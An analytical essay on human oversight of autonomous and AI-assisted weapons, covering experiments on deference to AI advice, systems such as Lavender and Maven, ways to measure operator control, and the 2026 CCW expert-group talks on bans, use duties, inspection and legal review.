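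Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so switching alone does not show over-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, separated switching from over-reliance. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They compared only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

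| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Same, share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch on correct advice, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's.

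Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. With two possible answers, guessing would get 50% right, so the public's 52% in practice is close to guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The adjustment includes practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and by then many more people had used AI.

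The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A participant who already had the right answer could not follow correct advice. They count the result as algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. If about half of the rounds had correct advice, as the random design implies, the cadets "rejected" it in about 89% of those rounds. That is hard to believe of people who had identified three-quarters of the aircraft correctly in practice. Most of them had probably agreed with the advice and kept their answer.

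These results may not fully apply to the drone's operator in setting 2, because her task is different. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas she sees the drone's proposal first and may never form a view of her own. They also had to act to follow wrong advice, while the drone's strike goes ahead unless she vetoes it. An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that this second difference matters. Its 2,784 participants, who were labelling data with an AI's help, were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, as a veto does in setting 2.

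*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied the decision to kill more directly. In two simulation experiments, participants identified people as enemy fighters or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot sometimes disagreed with the identifications, and participants reversed them even though the disagreement was random. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

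These results show that people can defer to worthless advice, but not how often trained operators do so in war. Research on other uses of AI has the same gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and that about a third used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

### Software that only recommends

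The capability definitions exclude decision-support systems, even if the person who approves the targets has in practice delegated the decision. If software proposes a target every twenty seconds, an operator who keeps up with it will decide on 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. Whether she is choosing targets or just processing them depends on what she does in the twenty seconds she has for each one.

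Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza is the most disputed case. Kahn and colleagues describe Lavender and a related program, Gospel, as systems that recommended targets and searched large databases of suspected fighters. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender produced a target. Kahn and colleagues consider this account probably wrong, based on a newspaper investigation from December 2024. They think what happened depended on how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike, under the army's rules of engagement.

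If the second account is correct, the operators were not rubber-stamping, but it does not follow that people decided on each target. Suppose that a commander accepts as a target anyone whom the software rates as 90% likely to be a fighter, and that these ratings are accurate. Among 1,000 people with exactly that rating, 100 will not be fighters. The commander has accepted this error rate without deciding on any of those 100 people individually. If nobody examines the cases one by one, the software determines who is on the list, and on McFarland's account its developers have taken over much of that decision.

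The two accounts therefore differ on who gave up the decision and how. In the first, operators gave it up by approving too quickly. In the second, commanders may have given it up openly by setting a threshold. Settling whether they did would require knowing how often people looked at separate evidence about an individual before a strike and how often they then refused, not just how many seconds approval took.

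The same question arises on a larger scale with the American system Maven, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

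A hundredfold cut in staff could mean that people no longer do most of the checking. It could also mean that they no longer have to copy coordinates between computers. If so, the twenty people who remain may have more time to think than the 2,000 had.

Kahn and colleagues add that an army can over-rely on software even if none of its operators has automation bias. Its procedures might require staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individual judgement would not detect this problem, because the operators would be following orders.

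### Time, information and refusals

Time per decision is the easiest thing to measure, because computers log it, but an average can mislead. If the operator's twelve drones all propose strikes within the same ten seconds and do nothing for the rest of the hour, the average will be one strike every five minutes. An inspector would have to look at the busiest moments and compare the time available with the time a proper check takes.

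Even an accurate measure of the time an operator had reveals little about the operator's judgement. The people who fired on the Tornado had about a minute, six times as long as the imagined operator, but that was not enough to make up for missing codes and a broad computer rule. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment in which people made diagnoses with an AI's help, shows that the link between time and good judgement is unreliable. Participants decided faster with AI support. When the stakes were low, slower decisions went with higher odds of rightly keeping one's own answer (by a factor of about 3.1), but lower odds of rightly accepting the AI's answer (by a factor of about 0.58). When the stakes were high, slower decisions no longer went with higher odds of rightly keeping one's own answer (the factor was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1).

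Another measure is the information available to the operator. An inspector could list what the screen shows, what other sources the operator can consult and whether the links to headquarters work. For the Tornado, such a list would have revealed the missing codes and communications before anybody fired. But it would also have counted the symbol on the crew's display as information available to them, although the symbol was the computer's conclusion. An operator can check a machine only with information that doesn't come from that machine, such as a second sensor or a call to someone who knows which aircraft are due back. Similarly, agreement between two Patriot batteries is poor confirmation if interference is affecting both radars.

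A list also doesn't show what the operator took in. The general who asked Hawley's team to study Patriot described crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and complained of their "lack of cognizance" of what was on their displays.

The rate of refusals seems more promising, because a person who never says no may not be deciding at all. Yet she may also have a very good machine. The rate depends on three things: the share *p* of the machine's proposals that are wrong, the share *H* of wrong proposals that she vetoes, and the share *F* of right proposals that she vetoes. The refusal rate is

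*R* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

Suppose that a drone proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 40 are wrong. Three operators each veto 50:

| Operator | Wrong strikes vetoed | Right strikes vetoed | Refusal rate | Wrong strikes that go ahead | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 35 of 40 | 15 of 960 | 5% | 5 | 86 points |
| Vetoes at random | 2 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 5% | 38 | 0 |
| Doubts the wrong cases | 0 of 40 | 50 of 960 | 5% | 40 | −5 points |

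All three have the same refusal rate, but only the first makes the attack more accurate. A unit with a quota for refusals could meet it by vetoing every twentieth strike. Refusing can also be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

The difference *H* − *F* fits the relational view better, because it measures how much the outcome depends on the operator's judgement of the particular target. If it is zero, her vetoes are no better than chance, whatever her place in the loop. But calculating it requires knowing which proposals were wrong, and in war people often learn this late or never.

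Trainers can get round the problem by feeding the operator a stream of proposals, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how many of the errors she catches. An operator who catches all 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. She would have to catch about 300 out of 300 to bring that figure down to 1%. Planting errors also makes them common, so the operator expects them, whereas the Patriot crews faced long stretches in which nothing went wrong.

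Hawley reports that the Army added situations like those of 2003 to its training and now teaches crews to question Patriot's classifications. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script. A crew's good score on familiar errors is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

It is also unclear when to measure the human's part. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army fields a system, so the Pentagon should certify them before it awards a contract. The argument is sound for the screen, the computer's rules and the points at which a person can step in, which are expensive to change later. But the people in charge of Patriot changed the operator's part several times after fielding it. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without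 permission, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles usually arrive before anyone can get permission.

The standby order, issued between the two shoot-downs, changed what "automatic mode" meant for the crews within days. An assessment of how the crews supervised the system on the day the Tornado was shot down would have been out of date by 2 April, when an officer trying to ready his launchers caused one to fire.

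## Whether rules should attach to weapons, functions or uses

After the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, American commanders kept the weapon and changed the orders for using it. States could similarly regulate autonomous weapons by placing duties on the people who use them. States could instead ban the weapons, as most have banned anti-personnel landmines, or forbid machines to perform particular functions, such as choosing which people to attack.

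Each type of rule applies differently to the imagined drone. To compare them, suppose the weapon ban follows the capability view and the limit on functions forbids machines from selecting people as targets.

| | Ban on the weapon | Ban on machines selecting people | Duties on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | Illegal | Legal | Legal, and the duties are easy to meet |
| Setting 2 | Illegal | Legal unless the target file describes people | Legal if the operator has enough control |
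| Setting 3 | Illegal | Legal unless the target file describes people | Legal within limits on area, duration and number of attacks |
| Who must comply | Governments, makers and sellers | Makers, and whoever writes or loads a target file | Commanders and operators |
| From when | Before production | From the design of the software or file | On every mission |
| Evidence of a breach | A working drone that can attack alone | A target file, or a pattern among the victims | Mission orders and records of attacks |
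| Easiest evasion | Deliver the drone without the software and add it later | Describe a rifle instead of a person | Set limits too wide to matter |

### A ban on the weapon

Under the Ottawa Convention of 1997, member states may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy those they own. A treaty on that model would cover the drone even while it was in storage, and even if its owners meant to use only setting 1.

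Frank Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), and in earlier work with Elvira Rosert on disarmament campaigns, that the landmine model transfers badly to autonomy because autonomy is a function that almost any weapon might have, not a category of weapon. A campaigner can put a landmine on a table to show what a treaty is about, but there is no comparable object for autonomy.

Sauer still wants states to accept a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and he thinks the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. He expects the negotiations to be hard, partly because such an obligation needs new diplomatic language and partly because armed forces don't want to give up something so useful.

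The landmine treaty's ban depends less on the type of object than this contrast suggests. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, so it bans a Claymore set off by a tripwire but allows the same Claymore set off by a hand switch. But most mines work in only one way, so the drafters could treat the Claymore as an exception. Sauer's point does hold for autonomous weapons, because they normally have several modes.

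The CCW has a precedent for banning one purpose of a common technology. A 1995 protocol to the convention bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not ban laser range-finders, even though some can damage eyes. The ban depends on the designer's intention, however, and the expert group declined in September 2026 to define autonomous weapons that way.

The same group argued over whether to state that the law of war applies "regardless of the technology used". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 3 September, records the American objection that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, depend on the technology. Russia wanted to keep the phrase. The Americans were right about the law, and their examples show that states can write rules for a particular kind of weapon.

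Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told the same meeting that a treaty must prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons and any system that people cannot use under the required measures of control. Other systems that fit the capability definition would remain legal, subject to binding duties.

The best argument for including flat prohibitions is that a manufacturer can consult them before spending money on a design, and a ministry can consult them before signing a contract. A duty to use the weapon carefully gives neither much reason to stop. Prohibitions also leave less for tired troops to interpret.

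A ban on autonomous weapons would be easier to evade than the ban on mines because the software can be supplied separately. A maker could deliver a drone with a camera and a computer but no program for choosing targets, then send the program when a war begins. The ban would have to cover the program too, but programs that recognise vehicles also have many civilian buyers.

### Limits on targets and functions

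Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* reports that an expert panel on autonomous weapons reached a conclusion close to Sauer's. The panel found it confusing to call a system autonomous, because only functions are autonomous. Marcel Dickow, who presented the technical side, said that a weapon switches between modes rather than sliding along a continuum of autonomy. Anyone who accepts these views has a reason to write rules for functions.

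In August 2026 the ICRC asked the expert group to add two such rules to its draft. One would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers them, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The words "presence, proximity or contact" also appear in the landmine treaty. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

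The phrase "designed or used" gives the anti-personnel ban two ways to apply. If the drone's maker supplies only a file for tracked vehicles, the drone is legal until somebody loads a file that describes people, after which using it is a breach. If the maker also supplies the file for people, the drone is arguably illegal from the start. The wording is less clear about a maker who supplies only the vehicle file but knows that customers can write their own.

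The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt the weapons. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires at anyone matching a profile would probably violate that standard.

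Better software could greatly reduce the risk behind the first concern and still leave it significant, so the ICRC's argument does not depend on today's software being poor. Image recognition may already be good enough to notice raised hands in daylight. But a wounded man lying still in a ditch looks much like a sniper lying there, and telling them apart may require knowing what happened a minute earlier.

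Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. He said autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm that attacks do. That may be true of a weapon that aims better at a target somebody has chosen, but it is harder to show for one that classifies people as targets.

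An army could try to evade the ban by writing a target profile for an object that people carry. A profile for a rifle, or for the signal of a particular phone, represents a thing, but the strike will hit whoever is holding it. The words "otherwise represents one or more persons" could cover this if a court reads them broadly. A motorcycle is a harder case, because it can itself be a target and its rider is fully exposed.

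The restriction to military objectives by nature would deal with the problem Brazil raised, that a lorry may be back with a farmer by the time the weapon finds it. Under the law of war, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A bus temporarily carrying soldiers, the ICRC's example, is a target only through its use, which can change before the strike. A tank is a target by nature, so it would still be one two hours later.

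This rule would restrict armies more than the ban on targeting people. The drone could not hunt supply lorries in setting 3, even if they carried ammunition, and a force whose enemy drove pickup trucks would have little use for that setting. The rule also doesn't address mistakes by the software, since an operator who loads a file for tanks has complied even if the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

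### Duties on use

Rules about use suit the relational view best because they directly regulate the person, the task and the conditions. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS has the fullest list of such rules. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement, including through machine learning during the mission, and place it under a responsible chain of command.

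By the final week of talks, the text no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it back, according to the United Nations transcript of that week's debate on human control. Such a limit looks redundant beside a limit on area, which has a more obvious purpose.

Limiting a weapon's search area and number of engagements is justified because it can reduce mistaken attacks even if the software is no more accurate. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and searches 100 square kilometres at harvest time, with two tractors in each square kilometre. If the software mistakes one tractor in 20 for a tank, the expected number of false targets is 100 × 2 × 0.05 = 10, enough to use up all eight missiles. Cutting the area to 10 square kilometres reduces the expected number to one. A limit of two engagements would not change the error rate, but it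 would cap mistaken attacks at two.

The ICRC told delegates that these duties set no maximum area or duration and that they reflect what armed forces already do. This makes them easier to accept but also easier to evade, because a commander could meet the requirement to limit the area by marking 5,000 square kilometres on the map.

States argued most about what human control requires after a weapon is launched. One proposal would have required people to be able to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. That wording would have ruled out the drone in setting 3, which nobody can contact. Singapore objected that it seemed to demand constant control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The air defence example fits a gun that shoots down missiles, but it has little bearing on a drone that searches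 for hours, for which constant contact is difficult but not absurd.

Israel disliked even the phrase "human judgment and control", because it suggests continuous supervision. In its view, people can exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate the system. The ICRC's position was partly similar. It said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. By that standard, setting 3 can be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful beside a farming town.

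The December draft similarly calls for people to be able to deactivate the system in time "and/or" for the system to have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The drone could meet this requirement without a radio if a timer disabled it after an hour.

Delegations disagreed more sharply about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary by case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to context. Bangladesh worried that expressions such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional. The ICRC read "can" more strictly, as requiring users to be able to take a measure, even if they need not take it each time.

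### What the expert group adopted

The group's report of September 2026 mixes the designs. A capability sets its scope, under paragraph 25, while most of its duties concern use.

The mixture makes the wide scope easier to accept. The drone is within the scope even if its owners never leave setting 1, but they then meet nearly every duty without effort. The narrower problem is that some weapons may fall outside the scope. An earlier draft had a sentence that also covered weapons needing only nominal human input after activation, and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 draft no longer had that sentence, so an army could add a meaningless button press and argue that its weapon was not autonomous.

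The report's prohibitions are in paragraphs 31 to 33. In their December wording they forbid three things:

- using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully
- using them when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires
- using them to attack civilians or civilian objects

All three concern use and follow from existing law. A government that already believes its flights in setting 3 are lawful gives up nothing by accepting them.

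The paragraphs that went beyond existing law, or beyond regulating use, were cut the most. The chair's draft of 3 September, the day before adoption, shows how much had been removed.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Text in the final week | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and selling | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that armies cannot use lawfully | Deleted | The text places no duty on the maker or seller |
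| Targets | Restrict use to "military objects" | Absent | Setting 3 may hunt lorries and buildings wherever existing law allows |
| Scale | Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | No number of engagements | A large area and many missiles may go together |
| The human part | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | It is easier to argue that marking the map is enough |
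| Weighing the circumstances | No qualification | "As feasible" | A busy operator may have to weigh less |

The restriction on targets was weak from the start. It limited them to "military objects", which could include a bus that soldiers are using. The ICRC cites the restriction as an earlier version of its own proposal, but the ICRC's term, "military objectives by nature", would exclude the bus.

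Israel supported reversing the word order to "control and human judgment" because it suggested continuous supervision less strongly. Greece accepted the change because the text still made clear that human beings exercise control. A speaker from Nottingham University objected that the draft had dropped "human" before "control" and before "chain of command". The chair's later summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, keeps the new order.

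Sri Lanka objected to "as feasible" because it could turn a legal duty into an operational preference and end up excusing unsupervised strikes in intense fighting. The law of war already uses the word "feasible", but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I pushes attackers to do more by requiring them to do *everything* feasible to verify a target. "As feasible" lets them do less when they are busy, so the operator with twelve simultaneous strikes could say that weighing the circumstances of two was all that was feasible.

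Some changes strengthened the draft. The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" were not in the December text, but by July the draft required the weapons' functions to be all four. On 3 September the chair removed "explainable" and kept the other three. Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal.

Delegates disagreed about how much remained. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would be hard to support if weakened further. Germany regretted the loss of the paragraph on making and selling, and said for the record that it still considered those issues part of any future negotiation. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, though he objects to its definition. Human Rights Watch thinks the report falls short of the progress the group had made but is a sufficient basis for starting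 negotiations.

The report is not binding. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye cited paragraph 46(a) to support its reading of the text as non-binding. In that paragraph, the group recommends that states endorse the elements without prejudice to later discussions. The group left decisions about its future work to the Review Conference in November.

### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

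By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number in favour of a binding instrument at 98, but one objection was enough to stop them under the consensus rule.

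Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording of a negotiating mandate changed over the week. A clear majority first backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what it meant. At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

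CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether future measures would be binding. The instrument's content is also unsettled. The mandate omits the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have committed states to more than guidance, so a text that only explained how existing law applies would fulfil it. Supporters of the ICRC's two rules now need consensus both on the rules and on making them binding.

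Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines did this after the CCW had produced only restrictions, and negotiated the Ottawa Convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be much stricter than anything states will agree to in the CCW, but it might bind few of the armies that use the weapons most.

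### What an inspector could see

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited how many tanks and other heavy weapons each side could hold, and inspectors could count them. Inspectors could count drones just as easily, but the count would reveal very little about how autonomously they operate, because a drone looks the same from the outside in every operating mode.

Inspecting a drone gives limited help in enforcing a ban on the weapon. An inspector with access to a working drone could open the menu, read the software and test whether the drone attacks without approval. But an army with a week's notice could delete the targeting program and reinstall it after the inspector left. Copying a file takes minutes, while rebuilding a stock of destroyed tanks takes months, so a clean inspection proves only that the drone lacked the program that day.

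Inspecting a drone's hardware can reveal a little about how it is used. A drone without a receiver cannot be in setting 1 or 2, so it would be hard to find an innocent explanation for a stock of armed drones with no radio or cable link. Having a receiver doesn't show that a drone is in either setting, because the operator may not be using it. Limits on onboard computers would be a poor substitute, since the simple drone described earlier has the same computer as the imagined one and uses it for other things.

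### Records of each attack

If inspectors cannot see a setting, they might be able to see what people did. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep tamper-resistant records of every engagement, so that they could later prove that a person had been in control. The proposal relies on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one pixel of a video changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. In outline, it would work like this:

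1. During an attack, the weapon system records what the operator saw, what she did and when.
2. The army keeps the recording and promptly sends its hash to an international body.
3. If somebody later questions the strike, the army shows the recording to inspectors, who calculate the hash again and compare.

This lets the army keep its sensors and tactics secret unless a strike is questioned, and it cannot edit the recording unnoticed in the meantime.

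A matching hash proves that the recording has not changed since the army sent the hash, but not that the recording was authentic. An army could fabricate a recording before sending its hash, and software that generates video has made this much easier than it was in 2013. Short deadlines for sending the hash would help, as would a sealed device in the drone that signs each recording as it is made. But an army that builds its own drones also builds the sealed devices, so inspectors would have to examine those as well.

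Inspectors could not watch every recording, but they could check a random sample, which would reliably expose a widespread practice but could easily miss an occasional breach. Suppose an army files 1,000 recordings of strikes, ten of which nobody approved. If inspectors pick 50 at random and can recognise an unapproved strike, their chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. They would have to examine about 260 for a 95% chance. If 100 of the strikes lacked approval, 50 recordings would give them a chance above 99%.

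Strikes that leave no recording are a bigger difficulty. The Harpy destroys itself and any recording on board when it hits a radar. The imagined drone may return from setting 3 with its recording, or an enemy may shoot it down. Only the file the operator loaded, the area she marked and the time of launch are certain to survive. These are enough to check duties about area and duration, but not to find out what the drone mistook for a tank.

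A treaty could address this gap by requiring the army to prove that a person approved each strike. Any strike without a recording of that approval would count as unapproved. This would make a ban on setting 3 far easier to enforce, because an army would no longer benefit from hiding the evidence. However, an honest army that lost its records in a fire would be treated as if it had broken the ban, and investigators would still have to establish that the explosion came from that army's drone.

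Recordings are also better evidence that an operator approved a strike than that she thought about it. Time stamps would show that an operator spent only half a second on each strike, but not that an operator who spent six seconds relied entirely on the machine.

The expert group's text has the beginnings of such a system. The speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors", which is close to what Gubrud and Altmann wanted armies to store. Unlike their proposal, the December draft gives outside bodies no role in investigating incidents and instead obliges states to have effective *internal* mechanisms to do so.

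### Legal review before use and after updates

A government's own lawyers would thus do most of the checking. Under the December draft, states should review autonomous weapons when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting them, to determine whether international law would forbid their use "in some or all circumstances". According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Mexico's delegate called such reviews necessary to identify in advance the conditions under which the weapons could be lawful.

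The words "some or all" let the reviewer of a weapon with several modes judge each mode separately. The drone's reviewer can approve setting 1 generally, setting 2 for operators who supervise no more than two drones, and setting 3 only over desert, for less than an hour and with the file for tanks. Her review of the weapon then sets limits on its use. If she does this before the ministry signs the contract, the ministry can still ask for software that enforces the limits. In a note for a March 2026 event, listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, SIPRI similarly wrote that procurement is when armed forces specify how people and machines will interact.

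The reviewer works for the government that wants the drone, and outsiders rarely see her conclusions. The December draft only encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also says states "should" conduct the reviews "in addition to their legal obligations", although Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires the protocol's parties to conduct them. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (March 2026) asked the group to delete those words so that the whole section could become binding.

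Updates can quickly make a weapon's review out of date. The December draft calls for a new review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. Peru's delegate said on 3 September that keeping this provision was particularly important. It is easy to judge whether a new missile is a significant change, but hard to judge a retrained recognition program, because its engineers may not know what has changed until they test it.

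Small updates can also add up. Suppose each one changes the drone's classification of 1% of the test pictures, which nobody considers significant. After 20 updates, the classifications of as many as 20% of the pictures may differ from those the reviewer approved. The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, not with the version before it. The army could also prevent the drone from arming unless the hash of its software matches that of an approved version. That would stop a unit from installing its own program, but a ministry that controls the list of approved versions could still do so.

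Some of the most important changes leave the system itself unmodified. Switching from setting 1 to setting 3 uses software that the lawyers have already seen. So does moving the drone from the desert to a valley full of farms, though the move can make a lawful flight unlawful. The Pentagon's directive can require fresh approval when the operating environment or the targets change substantially. The December draft requires the second review only when the system changes, so sending the unaltered drone to the valley would not trigger one.
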